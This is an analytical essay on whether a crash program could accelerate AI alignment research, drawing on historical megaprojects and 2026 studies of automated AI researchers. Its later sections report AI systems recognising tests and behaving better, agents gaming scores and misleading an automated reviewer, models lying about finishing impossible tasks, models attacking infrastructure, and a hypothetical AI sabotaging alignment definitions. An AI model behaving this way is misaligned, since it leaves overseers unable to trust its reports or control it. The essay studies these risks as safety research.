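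The German atomic project is a rough comparison for the Manhattan Project. Scientists in Berlin discovered fission, and in 1940 the government set aside a large part of a leading research institute there to study uranium. Yet Gosling writes that Germany was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, and that its government never managed a coherent strategy. Germany was short of resources and under attack, so organization cannot explain the whole difference. Still, the basic science that Germany shared with the United States in 1939 was not enough to produce a bomb by 1945. People who want a crash program for alignment can fairly argue that good ideas may go unused for years if nobody pays to develop them.

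The evidence that crash programs speed up discovery is much weaker. Warp Speed needed no major discoveries, and most of Apollo's open questions were about engineering or measurement. The Manhattan Project did produce new science, including implosion and much of the chemistry of plutonium. It probably did so far sooner than universities would have in peacetime, since they would have lacked the reactors and had little reason to study implosion.

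Before 1938, more money might not have been enough to discover fission. After Fermi's 1934 experiment, identifying the new substances it produced was one of the main problems in nuclear science, and some of the best researchers worked on it. They still took more than four years to recognize fission, mostly because they were looking for elements heavier than uranium. A larger budget would have paid for more experiments, and one of them might have revealed fission sooner. But no government would have started a bomb project in 1934, when the leading physicists thought atomic energy was impractical and nobody knew what such a project should try to build.

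Los Alamos solved implosion in a year because its researchers could describe the result they needed and test whether they had it. Some alignment work can be tested in the same way, such as when one team trains a hidden aim into a model and another team tries to find it. Agent foundations is more like nuclear physics in 1934, because its researchers are still looking for the right concepts. More money could bring more people to that search, but none of these three programs shows that it would lead them to the right concepts by a particular date.

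## Where crash programs failed, and whether alignment meets the conditions for one

People remember the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed because they worked, so these programs are a poor guide to how often crash programs succeed. Gross and Sampat wanted to learn from failed programs. Energy research after 1973, the War on Cancer and the search for an HIV vaccine all had large budgets and capable people but missed their main goals.

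### Energy research after 1973

In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and fuel prices rose sharply. President Richard Nixon responded with Project Independence, a plan to end the country's reliance on foreign energy, and compared it to Apollo. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, the government spent $40 billion in 2008 dollars on energy technology in the six peak years from 1975 to 1980. That was about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average.

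Apollo had one clear goal, but energy researchers had at least three. They had to develop a variety of fuels and technologies, make them profitable and reduce harm to the environment. These goals could conflict. For example, fuel made from American coal would replace imported oil, but it cost more and nobody knew much about its environmental effects.

NASA was also the customer for its own rockets, whereas new energy technology had to win over companies and households. Grossman (2009), in *The Apollo Fallacy and its Effect on U.S. Energy Policy*, argues that politicians mistook a commercial problem for an engineering one. Engineers could already make synthetic fuels, solar water heaters and electric cars, but not cheaply enough to compete. Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, add that government spending on energy research rose and fell with the price of oil,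 which discouraged private investors. Richard Nelson, the second author, had explained in 1959 why markets neglect basic research.

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation shows how a deadline can make things worse. Congress created it in 1980 and told it to reach production equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. Nobody had yet built a plant that could produce even a tenth of that, and one would have cost around $4 billion and used untested technology. Oil prices began to fall in 1982, companies pulled out, and in December 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed a law closing the corporation. A few months later, in Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*, Hans Landsberg wrote that Congress should have made learning the main goal and that the production target "merely distorted the effort".

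Some programs also lacked the necessary ideas. In 1993 the Clinton administration and the three big American carmakers set out to produce, by 2004, an affordable family car that got 80 miles per gallon. The program had $1.5 billion and ended in 2001. According to Grossman, reviewers concluded that no reasonable amount of extra money would have brought it closer to its goal, because it needed "breakthrough ideas".

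Energy research still achieved a good deal. *Energy Research at DOE* (National Research Council, 2001) reviewed government research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels from 1978 to 2000, which only partly overlaps with the peak years. Efficiency research cost about $7 billion and produced about $30 billion in economic benefits, mostly from three fairly small projects on buildings. The fossil fuel programs of 1978 to 1986, which included huge demonstration plants, cost $6 billion and produced $3.4 billion in benefits. The council found that the government had failed when it tried to force new technologies into use, but that efficiency standards had greatly encouraged innovation.

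### The War on Cancer

Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The effort that followed aimed to eliminate cancer as a major cause of death, according to *Changing the paradigm in the cancer war* (Cazap, 2013). Eduardo Cazap, who had then just graduated from medical school in Argentina, recalls that doctors understood little about the disease and that their only drugs were a few hormones and chemicals that kill cells.

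Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Moonshot Science*, think the program failed to find a cure because of this lack of knowledge. In their view, a crash program works when scientists already understand the problem well enough to concentrate on engineering a solution. By 1977, six years into the war on cancer, one of the program's own leaders was asking for something close to the patient model. Benno Schmidt, who had helped get the act passed, told the government that the work would need patience and steady support, according to *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey*.

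*What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* reports that cancer was still the second most common cause of death in the United States after half a century of research. But the research funding paid for much of what biologists now know about how cells become cancerous, and death rates for several major cancers have fallen. *Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* lists a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer and imatinib, a drug for one kind of leukemia, among the successes. Imatinib reached the market in 2001, thirty years after the National Cancer Act.

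Casadevall and Fang conclude from such benefits that a moonshot carries little risk, since even a failed one will produce something useful. That is reasonable for cancer, but when a problem has to be solved by a deadline, benefits that take thirty years to arrive help little.

### The search for an HIV vaccine

On April 23, 1984, US health secretary Margaret Heckler announced that government scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government paper of the same date, predicted that a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing" within two years. According to the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words*, Heckler went further and hoped that scientists could produce a vaccine in that time.

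The prediction about testing was nearly right, since the first small human trial began in Zaire in 1986. But more than forty years after the prediction, there is still no vaccine.

The optimism had some basis. Robert Gallo, who led the government team, recalled in *A reflection on HIV/AIDS research after 25 years* that by 1985 scientists had sequenced the virus's genome and knew most of its proteins. They could also copy the approach of a recent genetically engineered vaccine against hepatitis B. But most vaccines imitate the immunity that people develop after recovering from an infection, and people do not recover from HIV. Anthony Fauci, who led American research on infectious diseases for decades, says in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that a successful natural response is a "road-map" to a vaccine. HIV researchers lacked this guide, unlike the makers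 of the COVID-19 vaccines.

*Major Scientific Hurdles in HIV Vaccine Development* (Ng'uni, Chasara and Ndhlovu, 2020) describes other problems: HIV mutates extremely fast, nobody fully understands which immune responses would protect people, and there is no good animal model of the disease. The first vaccines to reach large trials had protected chimpanzees, but the trials, which enrolled about 8,000 people in North America and Thailand, showed in 2003 that the vaccines did not work.

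José Esparza, who had worked on HIV vaccines for more than 25 years at the World Health Organization and then the Gates Foundation, also blames fashion in *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?* (2013). He writes that nearly everyone first tried to produce antibodies that block the virus. After the failures of 2003, nearly everyone switched to training immune cells to kill infected cells, until a large trial of that idea failed in 2007. One colleague told him that "everyone was running after the same ball". The world spent almost $9.5 billion on the search between 2000 and 2013, but funders gave little to other ideas. Esparza recommended reserving perhaps 10 percent of the budget for them.

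Only one HIV vaccine regimen has ever reduced the risk of infection in a human trial. It cut the risk by 31 percent in a Thai trial published in 2009, but a redesigned version had no effect in South Africa. In the summer of 2026, researchers reported that a new kind of vaccine had produced protective levels of antibodies in an ordinary monkey, though only one animal reached that level, according to the Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy*. Gray (2026) expects it will be at least five years before the next trial large enough to show whether an HIV vaccine works.

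Treatment went much better. The first drug, AZT, was available by 1987, four years after scientists discovered the virus. Chemists had first made it in 1964 as a possible cancer drug, and Casadevall and Fang credit decades of earlier research on similar viruses for the quick response. People with HIV can now control the virus with one pill a day. Both efforts faced the same threat, but scientists knew enough to make drugs and not enough to make a vaccine.

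The vaccine research did not produce an HIV vaccine, but it has helped against other diseases and supplied part of the science that made Operation Warp Speed possible. *Forty years of investment in HIV research* reports that scientists stabilized the COVID-19 spike protein with methods developed for HIV's outer protein, and that four effective vaccines use the stabilized protein. *Leveraging lessons learned from the COVID-19 pandemic for HIV* adds that the network of clinics built for HIV trials was ready to test them.

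### The conditions for a crash program

The Congressional Research Service compared energy research with the Manhattan Project and Apollo on funding and three other criteria: whether people perceived a threat, whether the goal was clear, and who would use the technology. These explain the trouble with energy research fairly well. But they don't explain HIV. By the 1990s the threat was obvious, everyone wanted the same thing, and health agencies were ready to use a vaccine as soon as one existed. A crash program seems to need at least six things:

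1. The public and the government see a serious threat.
2. People agree on a specific goal.
3. Someone is ready to use the result.
4. Researchers already understand the underlying science.
5. They can test whether they have succeeded, and soon enough to learn from failures.
6. Many people can share the work.

The argument for the last condition is that a larger budget mostly pays for more people and equipment, which cannot help much if the work has to happen one step at a time. This argument does not rest on the failures above. A handful of programs is also too few to prove that every condition is necessary, and the Manhattan Project succeeded while meeting the fourth only in part.

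### A goal and a customer for alignment research

Alignment partly meets the first condition. Many AI company employees and much of the public are concerned about the pace of AI development, but voters rank AI well below other issues, and President Trump worries more about losing a race with China.

A definite goal is a harder condition for alignment to meet. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before a frontier training run, one that produces a company's most capable models, could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Regulators already require them in industries such as nuclear power. If governments adopted the proposal, alignment researchers would have something definite to produce.

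They would still have to agree on what a good safety case contains. A company could argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm, that its safeguards would stop a misaligned model, or that the model has the aims its developers intended. Only the last argument requires alignment, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that nobody can yet reliably give a model a chosen goal. Researchers also differ over how far ahead to look. Hobbhahn's first goal is to ensure that the first AI system to greatly speed up alignment research is not scheming, while Lifland wants high confidence that superintelligence will be aligned. A program with both goals could end up like energy research, with several goals and no agreement about which came first.

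Finding customers should be easier for alignment than it was for energy technology, which needed millions of buyers. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and several of them do alignment research themselves. They may still reject a method that makes their models slower or less useful. The National Research Council found the same problem in energy, where some projects met their technical targets but produced little economic benefit because nobody had a reason to adopt the results.

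A legal requirement for safety cases could give AI companies a reason to adopt better alignment techniques. Energy researchers often provided the evidence behind efficiency standards, which then encouraged companies to use better technology. Alignment researchers could likewise develop the tests that a safety case must include. Funding that work would be a good use of public money even if nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligence.

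### Testing success when the model may know it is a test

HIV researchers eventually got clear answers from trials on thousands of people. Alignment researchers can run tests much faster, but a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test, and a misaligned model that does not recognize the test fails it 90 percent of the time. If models never recognize the test, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment to

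(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8),

or about 2 percent. Now suppose that a misaligned model recognizes the test half the time and always passes when it does. Its overall chance of passing is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 percent, and a pass reduces the chance of misalignment only to about 12 percent. If it always recognizes the test, a pass tells the developers nothing, and they are back at 20 percent.

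Researchers who plant a hidden aim in a model have the great advantage of knowing what a test should find. But a method that finds every planted aim may miss one that develops by itself during ordinary training, just as HIV vaccines that protected chimpanzees failed to protect people.

Alignment also has no equivalent of the final HIV trial, because nobody can safely give a possibly misaligned superintelligence the chance to take over to see whether it does. Researchers can study smaller failures and try to work out what they imply about larger ones. This is better than no test, but the evidence becomes weaker as the models it has to cover become more capable.

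### Serial and parallel work

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment needs a few people to work through long chains of thought. If he is right, time matters more than the number of researchers, because the ideas build on one another and researchers can't work on them in parallel.

Suppose a problem needs 100 years of one researcher's time, of which 10 years' worth has to happen in sequence. With n researchers, it takes

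10 + 90/n years.

Ten researchers would need 19 years, a hundred would need just under 11, and a thousand would need slightly more than 10, so no budget would be large enough to meet a three-year deadline. If only 2 years of the work had to happen in sequence, a hundred researchers could finish in 2.98 years. A funder therefore needs to know how much of the work must happen in sequence, and nobody knows this for alignment.

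Some evidence supports Soares. ARC's questions about real-world data, for example, require too much background to hand to outsiders. The new HIV vaccine may be another example of slow work that depends on earlier steps. It guides immune cells through three stages, and two research institutes spent 14 years developing the approach together, even though the field had plenty of money.

But much of alignment research is easier to divide. One team can look for ways around a monitoring system while others test different models or build better monitors. ARC can give academics some of its mathematical problems. Soares's argument applies best to questions that nobody has stated clearly, since someone has to state a question before others can work on parts of it.

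Money can also help with serial work by paying for several chains at once. No chain would finish sooner, but funders would be less likely to spend ten years on a single wrong idea. Few people seem to have pursued original ideas, so there is probably room for more small groups that do. The groups would have to be independent, however, because a well-funded field can easily follow one idea at a time, as HIV research did.

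### Whether there are enough people

Gross and Sampat say it is an open question how quickly researchers and whole fields can shift to working on a crisis. For alignment, the answer depends largely on whom a program hires.

A field of 500 trained researchers with a three-year deadline would do 1,500 researcher-years of work without a crash program. If a program hired 1,000 beginners who needed two years of training, each trained researcher might spend a fifth of those two years teaching them. The teaching would take 200 researcher-years away from research, and the beginners would add 1,000 in the final year. Tripling the number of people would therefore raise the total by only 53 percent, to 2,300 researcher-years.

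If the same program hired 1,000 experienced AI engineers who needed only six months of training, the total would be 3,950 years of work, more than two and a half times the original. Most such engineers already work for AI companies or could easily get jobs there, so moving them to alignment research might also slow the development of more capable models. But they would be most useful for building tests and monitors, and might need much more than six months of training to contribute to theory.

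Federal funding for energy research fell steadily through the 1980s as oil prices dropped. If AI progress slowed for a few years, governments could also lose interest in alignment, just when there was time for slower work. A funding commitment of perhaps ten years would make it easier to persuade people to change careers despite that risk, even if the program expected to spend most of its money in the first three.

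### Which parts of alignment are ready

Some alignment work suits a crash program and some doesn't, as was true of the response to AIDS. The table gives rough judgments about four kinds of research.

| | Is there a clear target? | Do researchers know the science? | Can they test success? | Can many people share the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for hidden aims | Yes | Mostly | Yes for planted aims, less so for others | Yes |
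| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Yes | Mostly, for today's models | Partly, since models may evade it | Yes |
| ARC's estimates of what networks will do | Yes | Only for simple or untrained networks | Yes | Partly |
| A theory of what makes goals stable | No | No | No | Not yet |

Better tests and better monitoring are the strongest candidates for a crash program, and also the work most likely to help with safety cases. ARC's research shows that mathematical work can meet some of the conditions too, because researchers can check whether an estimate is more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation. Nobody yet knows whether ARC's methods can explain a large trained network.

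A theory of stable goals would explain when an AI system keeps the same goals as it learns, goes through more training or designs a successor. Researchers do not agree on what it means for a neural network to have a goal. They also have no good experiment to run, because a system that keeps its goals for a month may still change them once it becomes much more capable. A government that hired a thousand people to work on this would therefore not know what tasks to give most of them.

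### The reply that the Manhattan Project had open questions too

Supporters of a crash program can reply that the Manhattan Project also failed some of these conditions when it began. Nobody had yet produced a chain reaction or knew which way of making fuel would work. If the government had waited until the science was complete, it would not have had a bomb in 1945.

The Manhattan Project began with open questions, which is a good argument against demanding that every question be answered before a crash program starts. But most of those questions were about quantities, such as how much uranium a bomb needed or how many neutrons a splitting nucleus released, and physicists knew which experiments would settle them. Alignment researchers are still trying to work out what to measure when they study stable goals in AI.

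The reply is stronger as a warning that readiness is hard to judge at the time. In July 1941 an American panel could not promise any immediate use for uranium research, although the first bomb was four years away. In 1984 American officials thought an HIV vaccine was nearly ready for testing, but scientists are still looking for one that works. Someone applying these conditions in those years could easily have backed the wrong program.

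Funders can allow for such mistakes by starting small where the science is unclear. Landsberg's advice about synthetic fuels was to pay people to learn before setting a production target, and it applies here. Early research on the bomb was also cheap. Frisch and Peierls's short memorandum badly underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need, but it was definite enough for other physicists to check. Nobody has yet written a memorandum like that for a theory of stable goals, and paying several small groups to attempt one would cost very little.

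## Whether AI researchers can shorten the wait

A small group that starts on a theory of stable goals today will probably not finish it before a near deadline. Nesov answers that people could hand the unfinished work to AI systems. Whether those systems could finish in time depends on when they start, how fast they work, and how much of the research they cannot speed up.

If a program needs 17 years of human research, and after two years AI systems can do the research ten times as fast, the remaining 15 years of work take 1.5 years and the program ends after 3.5 years. But if 30 percent of the remaining work cannot go any faster, that part still takes 4.5 years. The other 10.5 years of work take 1.05 years, and the program ends after about 7.6 years.

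More generally, if a share f of the remaining work keeps its old pace and AI does the rest s times as fast, the program ends after

2 + 15 × (f + (1 − f)/s) years.

| Share of remaining work that AI cannot speed up | End date if AI works 10 times as fast | End date if AI works 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 4.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 30% | 7.6 years | 6.6 years |

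When 30 percent of the work is slow, making the AI another ten times faster saves only one year, while cutting the slow share to 10 percent saves almost three.

With a median forecast of 3 years until transformative AI, a 17-year project has a 2 percent chance of finishing in time. Shortening the project to 7.6 years would raise that chance to 17 percent, and shortening it to 3.5 years would raise it to 45 percent. These figures are too high because they assume the forecast stays the same, whereas AI systems that sped up alignment research tenfold would probably speed up AI development too.

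### The gap between useful and dangerous AI

The handoff therefore needs a period in which AI systems can do alignment research but people can still control them. In the example, this period has to last 1.5 years if AI can speed up all the work, and about 5.6 years if 30 percent of the work stays slow. If the period lasts only one year, the program will be late if more than about 7 percent of the work stays slow, however fast the AI is.

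OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in July 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, set out to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team first aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, and then to run it on a large scale. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over priorities. The team lasted only ten months, so its end is weak evidence about whether the plan could have worked.

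In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the idea a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence and describe how it might work. Developers start with an AI agent that they have good reason to believe is not scheming. Many copies of it help people work out how to align a slightly more capable agent and how to tell whether that agent is scheming. If the evidence is good enough, the new agent joins the research on its own successor, and people gradually delegate more of the work.

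This could make the useful period much longer, because each new agent would be more capable without being dangerous. But it requires a trustworthy first agent, small steps, and a correct assessment at every step. If each of ten assessments independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 60 percent.

The incidents of July 2026 are a bad sign for the gap, because AI systems did damage before anyone had shown that AI could run an alignment program. IFP reports that OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face and took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents. The systems were still far from taking control from people, so there may be a period when AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes that dangerous, but developers would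 have to guard the AI systems doing the research closely throughout.

### Problems with a quick test

AI systems have done best on alignment problems where they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten such problems, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

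For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and shared the results with all five agents before they tried again.

A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. An ordinary average would have given it one-third. This stopped agents from doing well by improving on only some of the benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions,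 and Chen and colleagues kept one additional benchmark secret from them.

On all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. IFP describes another Anthropic experiment in which two researchers and an AI worked on an open safety problem for similar lengths of time, five to seven days. The AI improved performance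 by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent.

Nesov claims that people can guide AI research only as well as they understand it. Chen and colleagues provide relevant evidence. They gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the human ideas added no measurable benefit. But every run began with a survey of published research, and when the agents worked on AI's tendency to agree with mistaken users, 98 percent of their methods built on the same approach from that literature. Earlier researchers had therefore guided even the runs that received no specific idea.

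Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the handoff plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65 percent. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 percent. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, so the two versions may differ more in other ways.

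The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what they were doing. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the tests themselves.

Their setup works only for failures that someone already knows how to measure. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so an agent could not try hundreds of fixes for them in a weekend. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

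### Research questions without a benchmark

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents without a benchmark. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors then graded what the agents wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike its training data.

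The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of access to Claude models, and computers for their experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues Kirgis surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on the engineering. But the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

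The agents started with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but gave up on them after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their money unspent. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but did not rethink the research.

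Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had done so well for Chen and colleagues. The most obvious difference between the setups was that Chen's agents could use a score to check whether an idea was working, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence and when to start again.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways. Developers have released stronger models since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers. Their results so far show what agents could not do in mid-2026, and a better model might already do more.

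### Theorems that a computer can check

In mathematics, AI systems have made much more progress on open questions. Mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A false step fails the check, whether a model wrote it by mistake or to deceive.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. According to the company, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, an unreleased model found the solution in about 88 hours and took another 17 to formalize and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied.

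On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, in 372 groups of related results. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. That is about 11 problems for each published group of results.

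OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable. He worried about the remaining proofs, some of which he thought would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

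Independent mathematicians have also found problems that Lean cannot catch. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, shows that the written Navier-Stokes proof does not match the Lean version. At one point, the estimate in the written proof is stronger than the one proved in Lean, so the code does not guarantee that the written argument is correct. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The model produced the proof and its Lean version in about four days, and Hansen's team published the mismatch four weeks after the release.

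In late October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another prize problem by proving that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists spent until November 10 checking that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted the result but wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

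Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem is weaker than the one OpenAI announced. Under the official statement of the problem, this kind of existence proof doesn't count unless it comes with further results about the theory, and he says the model did not supply them. Hansen's and Woit's criticisms could both hold even if every line of the Lean code is correct, because they concern whether the code proves what the paper or the press release claims.

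The Yang-Mills proof also comes closest so far to the handoff Nesov hopes for. It builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, said that Balaban's program was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles, and that ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. An AI system apparently did much of that work. Witten guesses that the other half of the problem is "pretty far off", because nobody has done similar groundwork for it.

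An earlier result by OpenAI's Astra also depended on earlier human work. Scientific American reports that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. This suggests that unfinished human work can be very useful to AI mathematicians, at least when people have stated the problem clearly and found a promising method.

### Deciding what to prove

Agent foundations needs definitions as well as proofs. Lean could check the proof behind logical induction, but not whether the theory describes sensible reasoning well.

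Work on a theory of stable goals would divide in the same way. Once researchers had defined what it means for a system to keep its goals, AI might quickly prove which kinds of system do so. People would still have to judge whether the definition fitted real neural networks. Fast theorem proving therefore shortens only part of the program. Finding definitions may be most of what remains, and Kirgis's agents were weakest at this sort of judgment.

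Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are especially concerned about questions that people systematically misjudge. One is what an honesty test on today's models implies about a far more capable model. Another is how to combine many separate findings into an overall estimate of how likely it is that the next system is not scheming.

Suppose developers think there is an even chance that a new model is scheming. AI researchers then produce ten papers, each with evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming double ten times, to 1,024 to one, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rest on one assumption and together provide no more evidence than a single paper, the odds are only two to one, and the chance of scheming is 33 percent. Developers who treated these papers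 as independent would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper reported its own result correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to find than those in human research, partly because developers train models on human approval. This training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment research developers might deploy a dangerous system that they believe is safe before that happens.

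All this could happen even if the AI researchers are not trying to sabotage the work. An AI that was would have the most freedom in conceptual research. A secret test might expose faked progress on a benchmark, and a false proof would be hard to get past Lean. But the AI could propose a definition of stable goals that left out the way its successor was dangerous. Every theorem about that definition could be true, so reviewers would have to notice the omission themselves.

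Current agents sometimes behave dishonestly, though not in every kind of work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and lied about having finished them in 29 percent of cases. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents' papers were bad for other reasons, which the original authors could recognize.

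### Whether earlier human work makes checking easier

Supporters of long-horizon research can reply that people judge answers better when they have already worked on the question. The researchers who graded Kirgis's agents had spent months on the same problems. One of them, Viet Nguyen, saw that his agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and then concluded that no such signal could work, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy. The Yang-Mills committee and Woit could compare the Lean theorem with an official problem statement that experts had written years earlier. Agent foundations has no such statement for most of its questions, and people could start writing some now.

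This may be worth far more than the few weeks of AI labor it saves. Suppose that clearer definitions and better ways to check them cut the slow share of our 17-year program from 30 percent to 10 percent. The program would end after 4.9 years instead of 7.6, so it could need almost three fewer years of useful but controllable AI. Nobody has measured the slow share for any alignment program, so these figures only illustrate how much could depend on it.

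AI systems could do some of the checking. The AI reviewers in Kirgis's study found many of the faults that the human authors found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But the reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. Both papers were also bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one. Bowkis and colleagues discuss dividing a hard judgment into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it. They doubt that existing methods are enough, because some of the smaller judgments would still be hard and nobody has a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

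Experience with a subject can also mislead reviewers. If theorists have spent ten years on the wrong idea of agency, they may find an AI system's extension of that idea convincing. Segerie's worry about entrenching bad ideas applies here. The safest preparation is work that helps people reject bad answers from any theory, such as lists of cases that any definition of stable goals must handle and counterexamples to earlier definitions.

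Researchers could test whether such preparation helps. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from AI, tries to find them. In agent foundations, researchers could plant flawed definitions among sound ones and compare reviewers who had a list of test cases with reviewers who did not. The time each group needed and the number of flaws it missed would give a first estimate of how much of the checking can be sped up.
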